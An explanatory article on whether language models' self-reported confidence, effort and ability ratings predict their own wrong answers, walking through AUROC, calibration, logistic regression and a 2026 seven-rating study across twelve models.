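# Can language models' self-reported confidence and effort predict their own task failures?

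## What the models are asked and how the answers are scored

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They answer questions, write code and draft documents, but they also make mistakes, usually in prose as fluent as their correct answers. A user can ask a model for a number rating how likely its answer is to be correct, how much effort the task took, or how able it is to solve the task. This number is called a self-report, or rating. Researchers can mark the answers right or wrong and check whether the ratings predicted the mistakes.

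Operators, the people or firms that run a model on real work, must decide whether to use a rated answer as it stands, pay an expert to check it, or try another model. Finding out whether the answer is right costs money, while the rating costs almost nothing. The rating is useful if poorly rated answers are wrong more often than well rated ones, by enough that the operator does not spend too much time checking correct answers. The model does not need to feel doubt or strain for the rating to be useful. A figure for effort could be a habit of phrasing picked up in training and still go up when the answers are wrong.

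### From token probabilities to stated confidence

Before researchers asked models how confident they were, they looked at the probability a model computes for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and took a low probability as a sign of uncertainty. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argued that these probabilities apply to particular wordings rather than to claims. When a claim can be phrased in many ways, the probability is split among the phrasings, so each one can look unlikely even if the model has no competing answer.

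The researchers trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to write after each answer how confident it was that the answer was correct, such as "61%" or "medium confidence". The training set held about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with GPT-3's own answers, each labeled with GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type. The researchers then tested the model on other kinds of questions, with mixed results. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated probabilities had a mean squared error of 22.0 in percentage terms, against 37.4 for the token probabilities and 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities had an error of 15.5, no better than the constant guess at 15.3, and the token probabilities did best at 10.4. The researchers say nobody had previously shown a model expressing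 calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model answer a question, showed it the answer again, and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. They took the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as P(True), the chance that the answer was correct. To measure confidence before the model had answered, they used P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". For this they added an extra output to the network and trained it on thirty sampled answers per question to predict how often the model would be right. They also tried a purely verbal version, training the model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in steps of ten per cent. Early experiments with this version showed no major gains and they dropped it, but they wrote that the idea deserved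 another look.

The new chat models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer and tends to distort the token probabilities. Their makers often did not release those probabilities either. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore asked the models to state their confidence, with prompts such as "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct". For comparison, they asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer came up. On a set of science exam questions called SciQ, ChatGPT's calibration error (roughly, the gap between stated probability and actual success rate) was 0.256 by counting, 0.234 with one guess and a stated probability, and 0.065 with four guesses and a probability for each.

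The same study reports a score it labels AUC, which is easy to mistake for the AUROC in other papers. It is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, which shows how accurate the model is on the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed. A model that is right 90% of the time scores about 0.9 even if its confidence ratings are random. On SciQ, this area rose from 0.752 with counting to 0.763 with four guesses, while the calibration error fell by three quarters. The stated probabilities matched actual accuracy much more closely on average but were not much better at picking out the wrong answers.

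*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, separately from AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On AUROC, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The paper tried five ways of asking large language models for their confidence: a plain request for an answer and a confidence, the same request with step-by-step reasoning first, a fresh chat in which the model judged an existing answer, a confidence for every reasoning step with the figures multiplied together, and the several-guesses format of Tian and colleagues. With the plain request, stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models tested, averaged 0.627 on AUROC, and GPT-3 averaged 0.513. Better prompts reduced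 calibration error but did little for AUROC. Newer models have since replaced all five, and these results matter now mainly because they led people to look for predictors other than confidence.

### Effort and ability

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, suspect that confidence, a single concept reported as a single number, may not be enough to predict failure, however it is elicited. They borrow from cognitive appraisal theory, a framework in psychology that divides a person's assessment of a situation into separate judgements, such as how much effort it will take and how controllable it is. Their models rate effort and ability along with confidence and four other things. The prompt includes the questions "how much effort did you expend" on the task, "how well would you rate your ability to solve the given task" and "how confident are you that you solved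 the task correctly", each answered on a scale of 1 to 10. It explains the ends of the scale but doesn't otherwise define "effort".

Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the word "expend" deliberately. They decided against asking how much effort the task requires, reasoning that such a rating describes the task's difficulty and does not reflect the model's capability. A model could well give the same number in answer to both questions, however.

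Psychologists had already compared these ratings in people. *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving* (Hoch, Sidi and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with verbal logic problems and non-verbal reasoning tasks. Participants gave a rating after each item, and each participant gave only one kind throughout (mental effort, difficulty or confidence), so that one rating could not influence another. All three predicted success well, confidence and difficulty about equally and effort less so. Effort's only advantage over confidence was a stronger link with response time. Difficulty is the rating that Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose to leave out.

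Results from one set of logic puzzles may not hold for other tasks. A 2024 meta-analysis by David and colleagues pooled earlier studies of how perceived mental effort relates to people's judgements of their own learning and to what they actually learned. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite it, along with two other works, as evidence that effort and difficulty ratings have a mixed record and that their usefulness depends on the type of task.

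High effort may predict success, as when a student does better by working hard, or failure, as when a student struggles with a sum. For scoring, Bhattacharyya and colleagues reverse the effort scale, so that low effort counts as a prediction of success. Models should not be held to a standard that people do not meet. Hoch and colleagues start from the observation, well established in educational research, that people base their reports of confidence on indirect cues and not on their actual success. Such reports can still be useful if the cues correlate with being right.

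### Pairs and ranks

All of these studies produce a list of answers with a rating and a mark for each. The mark is usually right or wrong. When a task gives a graded score, such as the share of tests a program passes, researchers choose a cut-off and count anything below it as a failure.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Imagine an operator who flags every answer with a rating below some threshold and then slides the threshold from the bottom of the scale to the top. At each position, plot the share of failures flagged against the share of successes flagged by mistake; the area under that curve is the AUROC. An equivalent definition is easier to use. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success has the more favourable rating, with a tie counting half:

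AUROC = P(success rated better) + ½ · P(tie)

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate successes from failures, regardless of how high or low the ratings are overall. Random ratings score 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means that the ratings tend to rank successes and failures in the wrong order, as they would if the assumed direction of the relationship between effort and failure were wrong.

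To compute a Spearman correlation, one ranks the ratings and the marks separately, giving tied values the average of the positions they share, and then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that high ranks in one set have no tendency to go with high or low ranks in the other.

The following ten answers, which are invented, show both scores at work.

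| | Confidence | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Six correct answers | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 |
| Four wrong answers | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 4, 6, 7, 7 |
| AUROC | 13/24 = 0.54 | 22/24 = 0.92 (reversed) |
| Spearman correlation with correctness | 0.10 | −0.72 (raw) |

Six correct answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. On confidence, 16 pairs are ties because nearly every answer is rated 9 (such crowding at one end of the scale is called saturation). The correct answer has the higher rating in 5 pairs and the lower in 3. With one point for each of those 5 pairs and half a point for each tie, confidence scores 13 out of 24, barely better than chance. On effort, the correct answer has the lower rating in 21 pairs, the same rating in 2 and the higher in 1, for a score of 22 out of 24. The Spearman figures show the same pattern, and the one for effort is negative because correct answers go with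 low effort.

When answers are marked only right or wrong, Spearman correlation is harder to interpret than AUROC because its size also depends on the failure rate. For a large set of answers without tied ratings, it is about √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 · AUROC − 1), where p is the share of failures. A rating that separated right from wrong perfectly would reach 0.87 if half the answers failed, but only 0.52 if a tenth did. A correlation of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 in a set with 50% failures and about 0.79 in a set with 10%. Spearman is better suited to graded scores, because AUROC uses only which side of the cut-off each score falls on.

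### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose the operator reads the invented confidence ratings as probabilities, with 9 meaning 90% and 8 meaning 80%. The model's average predicted success rate is then 88%, while its true success rate is 60%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) defines overconfidence as the predicted success rate minus the true success rate, which here is 28 percentage points.

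An overconfident model is poorly calibrated. Lin and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, the answers to which it assigns p are correct with probability p. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers commonly sort its answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is called the expected calibration error.

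A model can be overconfident on average and still rank its answers well. If the model in the example states 95% for every correct answer and 90% for every wrong one, its average confidence is 93% and its accuracy is only 60%. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 92% picks out all four failures. If it instead states 60% for all ten answers, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the operator can't tell which answers to check. Xiong and colleagues found nearly this in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the mistakes. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite combination. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most still separated the tasks they could do from the tasks they could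 not at better than chance.

Poor calibration is much easier for an operator to fix than a failure to separate good answers from bad ones. If a batch of marked answers shows that the model succeeds 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the operator can treat 90 as 60. Tian and colleagues fitted a single number on a fifth of their data, which cut ChatGPT's calibration error on SciQ, with one guess per question, from 0.234 to 0.084. Such a correction rescales the confidence scores without changing their order, so it cannot raise AUROC, which Kadavath and colleagues describe as "indifferent to calibration". For example, if a model gives a 9 to both good and bad answers, rescaling the 9 will not separate them.

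An effort rating of 4 out of 10 has no obvious equivalent as a success rate, but logistic regression can turn ratings into probabilities. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a number z, and converts z into a probability of success with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Researchers choose the weights that make the outcomes in a set of marked answers as probable as possible, then apply them to new answers. With a single rating, this changes the scale but keeps the order of the answers, or reverses it if the weight is negative, as it would be for effort. With several ratings, it can produce a new order, and scores such as pseudo-R² and the Brier score help to judge whether combining the ratings was worthwhile.

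### What a middling AUROC buys

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 20% of the successes will flag 50 wrong answers and 180 correct ones. Only about 22% of the flagged answers are therefore wrong. Of the 770 answers that pass, 50 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.5%. These catch and false-flag rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72 if the ratings of successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width.

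Nearly four in five of the 230 checks find no error, but 230 random checks would have found only 23 errors. Under the same assumptions, a rating with an AUROC of 0.627, GPT-4's average, would have to flag about 32% of the successes to catch half the failures, and about 15% of its flags would be correct. With an AUROC of 0.90, it would have to flag 3.5% of the successes, and 61% of its flags would be correct.

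The failure rate matters as much. If 400 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and the original threshold still flagged half of the failures and 20% of the successes, about 63% of the flagged answers would be failures, while the AUROC would stay the same. Xiong and colleagues therefore also report scores that depend on the proportion of right and wrong answers.

Whether the operator should act on the flags depends on how much an error costs relative to a check. In the earlier case with 10% failures and an AUROC of 0.72, if a check always finds and repairs an error, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when an error costs more than about 5 times as much as a check. Checking an unflagged answer is worthwhile when an error costs more than about 15 times as much. At this threshold, the operator therefore does best to check nothing when the ratio is below about 5, only the flagged answers when it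 is between 5 and 15, and everything when it is above 15.

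## Ratings given after the answer: effort, ability and confidence compared

The ten invented answers in the previous section were designed to favour effort over confidence. In May 2026 Bhattacharyya and colleagues made the same comparison with real answers. They gave 38 tasks to twelve language models, asked for seven ratings after every answer, and concluded that effort and ability match or beat confidence as predictors of failure in most settings. Their data support this, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on whether one picks the rating before or after seeing which predicts best.

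### Seven ratings in one reply

Three of the models are proprietary: GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other nine have public weights and range in size from DeepSeek V3.2 down to a LLaMA model with three billion parameters. The tasks cover eight domains: coding, mathematics, science, multilingual questions, reasoning about the everyday world, understanding people, known weaknesses of language models, and traditional language-processing tasks such as simplifying a text. The Standard set of tasks comes from BIG-Bench, a public collection, and the Hard set comes from newer benchmarks. Each set averages about 400 items per domain. The Hard items include 332 competition programming problems and 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that specialists wrote to challenge the strongest models.

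Most earlier studies of stated confidence used only one kind of task. A general assistant receives all kinds, and its operator may not know which kind will come next, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask which rating best predicts failure across the whole mixture. On a mixture, a rating can reach a high AUROC merely by being less favorable on hard tasks than on easy ones, even if it does little to identify which answers within a task are wrong.

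The prompt contains both the task and the questions about it, and the model responds to everything in one reply. It gives its answer first, then a short description of what it felt while solving the task (which the analysis does not use), and then the seven ratings. Besides confidence, ability and effort, these cover how well it understood the problem, how pleasant the task was, whether the task helped or hindered its goals, and how the task affected its self-esteem. The researchers class confidence, effort, ability and understanding as ratings of competence, and the other three as affective. They leave "goals" and "self-esteem" undefined because neither has a clear meaning for a language model, and record whatever number each model gives by default.

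Asking about effort spent rather than effort required draws on research on human learning, which separates the effort a person chooses to invest from the effort a task demands, although work on cognitive load often treats the two as interchangeable. The reversed effort scale fits this distinction a little poorly, since chosen effort might well improve the answer. The scale works only if models report more effort on the items they get wrong, and a plain difficulty rating would show the same pattern.

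The researchers always ask for confidence last so that it cannot influence the other six ratings, which they ask for in random order. Those earlier ratings can still influence confidence because they remain in the model's context. For example, a model that has just rated its ability at 9 may be more likely to give 9 again. However, the order probably explains little of the difference between effort and confidence, since four of the models gave very similar ratings when the researchers asked for them one at a time.

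*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) instead requests the rating in a separate call, as a number from 0 to 100 with no reasoning allowed. Its title states its main conclusion. If reported confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer, confidence may be at a disadvantage when the rating is requested after the answer, because reporting low confidence undercuts what the model has just written, whereas reporting high effort doesn't. This is a conjecture that the seven-rating study does not test.

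The study counts an answer as a failure if it does not match the answer key. Most tasks use exact string matching, so a correct answer in unexpected words is marked wrong, which no rating could be expected to predict. A separate language model marks some tasks with free-text answers. At least one result suggests that some recorded failures are not real mistakes. Claude scored 2.3% on 43 moral comparisons with a binary answer key, where guessing would score about 50%. Refusals or wrongly formatted answers seem a likelier cause than bad judgement.

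### Effort and ability against confidence

Bhattacharyya and colleagues computed the AUROC of every rating for each model, separately on the Standard and Hard sets, and compared the best rating with confidence. On the Standard set, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points (0.101 AUROC) for the proprietary models and 8.4 points for the open ones. On the Hard set, the average gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively. The best rating was usually effort or ability, particularly on the Hard set.

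Gains of this size would matter to an operator because they are about as large as the gap between the AUROCs of 0.627 and 0.72 in the previous section's example.

The affective ratings were consistently weaker. Within single domains, none reached an AUROC of 0.65 for the larger models. In the overall comparison, an affective rating came first only for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen 3. That model's seven ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the result provides little evidence about pleasantness or self-esteem in particular. The weakness of the affective ratings shows that asking extra questions doesn't help by itself. It also suggests that models aren't just rating everything a little lower after a bad answer, since that would have shown the effect on all seven ratings.

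For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set the cut-off for failure at 0.5. These tasks include competition programming problems and rewriting physics headlines as press-release titles. The headlines are scored with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text. The cut-off is convenient but rather arbitrary. A program that passes 60% of its tests counts as a success, although no one could rely on it, and a good headline may count as a failure because it shares few phrases with the reference.

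The researchers therefore also report Spearman correlations, which use the graded scores unchanged. The two measures agree on the main pattern. All the competence ratings are informative for the larger models, while effort and ability are more reliable than confidence for the smaller open ones.

The average rating on each task also correlates with the model's accuracy on that task. On the Standard set, GPT's correlations are −0.66 for effort and 0.52 for confidence, and Claude's are −0.55 and 0.61. On the Hard set, GPT's strengthen to −0.93 and 0.88. Effort is not reversed here, so its correlations are expected to be negative. These correlations are far stronger than a middling AUROC would suggest, but they compare whole tasks. GPT's ratings can therefore help an operator with a mixture of tasks tell which ones it does badly, but the correlations don't show whether the ratings identify wrong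 answers within a task, which is what an operator running a single task needs to know.

### More elaborate ways of asking for confidence

A fair comparison should include prompts meant to improve confidence ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried three that Tian, Xiong and their colleagues had used: step-by-step reasoning, a rating at every step, and four guesses. They tested these on four models and a small group of Standard tasks, and compared the resulting confidence ratings with the plain effort and ability ratings.

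For GPT, the ability rating reached an AUROC of 0.89. Confidence reached 0.88 with a rating at every step and 0.89 with four guesses, so switching to ability would not improve accuracy, though producing a single number takes less computation than producing four guesses. For Claude, ability was the best option, also at 0.89. Effort had a clearer advantage for the open models. Better prompts improved their confidence ratings considerably, but plain effort stayed well ahead, at 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for LLaMA.

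The comparison covers only methods that fit in a single reply. It leaves out counting how often repeated answers agree, which takes more computation but does not depend on any rating. The researchers also did not try the elaborate prompts on effort ratings, which might have improved too.

The AUROCs in this comparison are also higher than in the rest of the study, partly because of the choice of tasks. To save money, the researchers sorted the Standard tasks into five clusters and used one representative task from each. The models' average accuracy ranged from 89% on the easiest, a test of cause and effect, to 4% on the hardest, which asked for the pronunciation of Japanese characters drawn in text symbols. Based on the published item counts and average accuracies, a rating that ranked the tasks by difficulty but was identical for every item within a task would have an AUROC of about 0.80.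 A score of 0.89 is better than that, but much of the increase from 0.5 to 0.89 could be achieved without any information about whether a particular answer is right.

### Picking one rating in advance

Confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the best of the seven can never do worse than confidence, even if the other six are useless. Luck explains only a little of the reported gain over confidence. With roughly 3,200 items in each set, picking the highest AUROC after the fact would add about one point if all seven ratings were equally good. The bigger problem in practice is that the best rating differs between models, and an operator can identify it only by marking a batch of answers first.

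A fairer test uses a rating chosen beforehand. Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this possible by publishing scores for 17 categories, which come from sorting the tasks in five ways: by mental operation, kind of knowledge, quick or deliberate thinking, type of reasoning, and whether the answer is objective. With the answers of all twelve models pooled, the average AUROC over the categories is 0.664 for confidence, 0.682 for effort, and 0.710 for the best rating in each category. Always using effort therefore gains 1.8 points over confidence, while picking the best rating for each category after seeing the results gains 4.6.

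| Category | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.642 | 0.698 | 0.698 (effort) |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Quick thinking | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Deliberate thinking | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Judging against criteria | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.771 (ability) |
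| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |
| Mean of all 17 categories | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

Effort's small average gain over confidence is uneven across categories. Effort beats confidence in 13 of the 17 categories, by about five points on average, and loses in the other four by about nine. An operator whose work resembled the 13 would do better using effort, but one who mostly asked factual questions would do much worse. The 17 categories come from sorting the same tasks in five ways, so they are not independent tests.

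Pooling the models has a drawback, since an operator normally runs one model at a time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report, for each model, how much the best rating per category gains over confidence and over effort. Subtracting the gain over effort from the gain over confidence gives effort's lead over confidence, averaged here over the five sortings.

| Model | Effort's lead over confidence (points) |
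|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B, instruct | 13.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, instruct | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 5.3 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 4.1 |
| Phi 4 14B | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | −3.4 |

The lead averages about four points, which is more than the pooled 1.8 but less than half the lead in the best-of-seven comparison for most groups of models. For GPT, confidence beats effort by two to five points in all five sortings, so switching GPT from confidence to effort because of the headline result would have made error detection worse.

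The models in each of the two Qwen pairs are the same size but were trained differently. The instruct versions answer directly, while the reasoning versions write out their working first. In the larger pair, effort's lead is 13.3 points for the instruct version and 2.9 for the reasoning version. In the smaller pair, it is 7.7 and 3.2. Perhaps writing out the working gives a model a better basis for its confidence rating, so its effort rating adds less. Two pairs from one family cannot establish this, but if true, it would matter for newer systems, many of which reason before they answer.

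When results are split by subject domain and all twelve models count equally, effort is still the best predictor more often than any other rating. But for the strongest models, GPT and Claude, confidence is the best predictor in the most domains. Claude's result seems at odds with the table above, where its effort rating leads by 5.6 points. This may be because the table's categories mix domains and combine Standard with Hard tasks. Effort may have an advantage when tasks differ widely that shrinks when they share a domain and difficulty level.

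The domain results also change with difficulty. On Standard tasks, confidence is most often the best predictor in three domains: known weak spots, understanding people and understanding the world. On Hard tasks, it is most often the best predictor in coding, mathematics and multilingual questions. The most frequent best predictor also changes between Standard and Hard tasks for some models, from confidence to effort for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and from understanding to confidence for Phi. An operator therefore could not safely choose a rating for Hard coding tasks based on how well it worked on Standard ones.

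### Recalling facts and working things out

The subject of a task did not predict which rating would work best, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the tasks in five ways according to what they require a model to do. Three other language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) assigned each task to a category by majority vote. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People checked the final assignments.

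The clearest contrast is between factual and procedural knowledge. On factual tasks, ability scores 0.856, confidence 0.825 and effort only 0.683. On procedural tasks, such as debugging a program or finding a checkmate, effort scores 0.769 and confidence 0.681. The researchers argue that recalling a fact correctly need not take more or less effort than recalling it wrongly, so effort is less informative on factual tasks. Ability and confidence are more relevant there because the model either has the fact or lacks it. In a long calculation or program, more steps mean more chances to make a mistake, and a model that reports a lot of effort may be responding to the number of steps.

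I'd expect the split to survive in some form, but the numbers lean heavily on one test.

The factual category has 800 items across four tasks, and 500 of them come from AA-Omniscience, a quiz that tests whether models invent facts. The six main models scored between 14% and 57% on the quiz, but averaged 93% on another of the tasks, the easier of two sets of questions about the periodic table. Because the four tasks differ so much in difficulty, a rating could reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by separating them, without distinguishing right from wrong answers within any of them. Effort has a lower AUROC than that, which suggests that models often report little effort on quiz questions they get wrong.

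The same quiz also appears in the categories for quick thinking and for judging against criteria, so it is part of three of the four categories in which effort predicts failure less well than confidence. It would take more factual tests to tell whether effort predicts poorly on recall in general or mainly on obscure quiz questions. The researchers also chose these categories after finding no pattern across subject domains, so the split is best treated as a hypothesis to check on new tasks.

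Failures are harder to predict on some kinds of task than on others, whichever rating one uses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took the highest AUROC among the seven ratings for each model on each task, then used a regression to estimate the effect of task type, controlling for the model's accuracy on the task and for differences between models. Factual tasks scored 8.5 points above conceptual ones, which had a baseline of 0.644. Tasks that need only retrieval scored 13.4 points above commonsense reasoning, which had a baseline of 0.626. Tasks that call for deliberate thinking scored four points below those that call for quick thinking.

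Accuracy had no significant effect in these regressions, so the advantage of retrieval does not seem to come from retrieval tasks being easier. Among reasoning tasks, failures were more predictable on the easier ones, and the type of reasoning made no significant difference.

This analysis works within single tasks, so a rating gets no credit for distinguishing one task from another. The baselines are therefore modest, at 0.63 to 0.68, and even these overstate how well the ratings predict failure, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings separately for each model and task. Choosing this way inflates the scores more on small tasks, and many of the tasks are small. If the seven ratings were pure noise and unrelated to one another, the best would average about 0.61 on a task with 50 items, half of them correct, and about 0.56 on one with 150. Real ratings are correlated, which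 reduces the effect, but some of the apparent signal on the smaller tasks must be luck.

When tasks are sorted by mental operation, failures are most predictable in the category of creating something new, at 6.9 points above the baseline for analysis. This does not fit the researchers' claim that retrieval failures are consistently more predictable than failures in reasoning or synthesis. The category holds only three tasks, two in programming and the headline rewriting task. Failures in writing code may be easier to predict than the researchers' claim implies, or the 0.5 cut-off may have made them easier to predict.

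Models may also differ in which tasks they judge themselves well on. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?*, which includes several models of about seven billion parameters, reports that some evaluate their own answers better in mathematical reasoning and others on factual or commonsense questions. So even if models on average rate their answers more accurately on recall than on reasoning, a particular model might not.

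### Evidence from other models

As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the seven-rating comparison. The models in it are already dated, and the ones that supplied the ratings are older than the three that sorted the tasks. It is not known whether effort keeps its lead on current models, and the results for GPT and the reasoning versions of Qwen give some reason to doubt it.

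Later work shows that confidence can score higher than its average of 0.664. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks and compared correct with incorrect attempts only within groups of equal difficulty, so that a rating could not score well simply by being lower on hard items. Stated confidence still reached an average AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps. The models, tasks and prompts all differ from those of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, so the higher figures do not show that confidence has improved. But because confidence can score this well, an operator should adopt an effort rating only if it beats a well-elicited confidence rating on the same model and tasks.

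## Combining the ratings in classifiers and reading them as probabilities

An operator can collect both effort and confidence ratings with one prompt. Adding the effort rating helps only if it predicts failures that the confidence rating misses. The effort rating would add nothing if a model reported high effort exactly when it reported low confidence.

### Adding a rating to confidence

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked this with logistic regression. For each model, they first fitted a regression that estimated the probability of an answer being right from confidence alone. They measured the fit by the log-likelihood, L, which is the sum over all answers of the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, right or wrong. L is negative and gets closer to zero as the fit improves. They then added one other rating, refitted the regression and measured how much L changed.

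They express the fit as McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − L(ratings) / L(null)

The null regression ignores the ratings and gives every answer the same probability, the overall success rate. Pseudo-R² is therefore 0 when the ratings are no help and 1 when the regression predicts every outcome with certainty. The name comes from the R² of ordinary linear regression, which, as UCLA's *What are pseudo R-squareds?* sets out, compares the squared errors of the predictions with the squared distances of the outcomes from their mean. Several versions exist for right-or-wrong outcomes. Menard (2000) compared them and preferred this one, according to CBU statistics Wiki's *How do I summarise a fit for a logistic regression model?*

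The increase in pseudo-R² shows how much the second rating contributes. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether the increase could be luck:

Λ = 2 × (L(confidence and rating) − L(confidence))

If the added rating had no predictive value, Λ would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. When all six other ratings are added at once, the distribution has six degrees of freedom.

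Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong. L(null) is then 1,000 × ln 0.5, or −693. If confidence alone brings L to −660 and adding effort brings it to −600, pseudo-R² rises from 0.05 to 0.13. Λ is 120, far more than chance would produce if effort added no information.

In the real data, effort usually raised pseudo-R² more than any other single rating when added to confidence. For open models, it added up to 0.11 on Standard tasks and 0.14 on Hard ones. For proprietary models, no single rating added as much as 0.05 on Standard tasks, but the gains were larger on Hard tasks, where ability added 0.115 for Claude. The affective ratings (pleasantness, goals and self-esteem) added almost nothing individually. Adding all six ratings to confidence raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.17.

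Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that a pseudo-R² of 0.2 typically counts as an excellent fit, so these increases are substantial. When half the answers are wrong, an increase of 0.11 raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome by about 8%, for instance from 0.55 to 0.59. Much smaller increases can be statistically significant. With 3,200 answers, half of them wrong, an increase of 0.001 is significant at the 5% level.

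The increase also tends to be larger when confidence alone is a poor predictor. When a model gives nearly every answer a 9, a regression on confidence can barely separate successes from failures, so adding any rating that varies sensibly will look like a large improvement. This probably explains much of the difference between open and proprietary models. The researchers do not report the reverse test, which would start with effort and add confidence, so an operator who has already switched to effort can't tell from these figures whether to keep asking for confidence.

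### Averages and decision trees

The simplest way to combine seven ratings is to average them, which requires no marked answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this and two methods that learn from marked answers, both built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts answers into groups through a series of cut-offs, such as "effort above 6" followed by "ability below 8", and uses each group's success rate as the prediction for the answers in it. A random forest grows many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers used 200 trees for each method and compared the resulting AUROC with that of a logistic regression on confidence alone.

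| Change in AUROC | Standard, proprietary | Standard, open | Hard, proprietary | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.121 | −0.068 | −0.110 | −0.100 |
| Random forest | +0.033 | +0.092 | +0.082 | +0.147 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.053 | +0.107 | +0.107 | +0.169 |

The averages don't show how much the models differ. For the random forest on Standard tasks, the mean gain across the three proprietary models is only 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.072, so at least one of the three must have lost AUROC.

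The researchers attribute the failure of plain averaging to some ratings being more useful than others. An average weights the affective ratings as heavily as effort and ability. A simpler cause may be that effort was not reversed before it was averaged. The researchers state that they reversed it when scoring it alone, but they describe the average only as a mean of all the ratings.

We can pair the confidence and effort ratings for the ten invented answers from the first section in the order listed. Averaging confidence with reversed effort then gives an AUROC of 0.88, slightly below the 0.92 for effort alone. Averaging confidence with raw effort gives 0.06, because nearly every wrong answer then scores higher than the correct ones.

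A rough calculation for seven ratings supports the same conclusion. Suppose that the four competence ratings each have an AUROC of 0.68, that the three affective ones carry no signal, and that ratings correlate at 0.6 within each group but not between groups. If all seven are normally distributed with equal variance, their average has an AUROC of 0.67 with effort reversed and 0.61 without. The reported losses of 7 to 12 points look more like the result without reversal, but an affective rating that varied much more than the others could also lower the average's AUROC. Either way, an operator who wants a simple average should reverse effort and leave out the affective ratings.

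### How much of the classifiers' gain is real

The comparison favours the tree methods in two ways. They receive six more ratings than the logistic regression, which uses only confidence. They can also reorder the confidence ratings, for example if a model's 10s are wrong more often than its 9s, while the logistic regression can only keep or reverse their order. The study does not include gradient boosting on confidence alone, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the extra ratings.

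A simpler classifier gained much less, though against a stronger baseline. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared a logistic regression on all seven ratings with the best single rating in each of 19 task categories, using cross-validation and averaging over the twelve models. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.004, for judging against criteria, to 0.059, for mathematical reasoning, and averaged 0.024. An operator who already knows the best rating for a type of task would gain two or three points of AUROC on average by combining it linearly with the other six.

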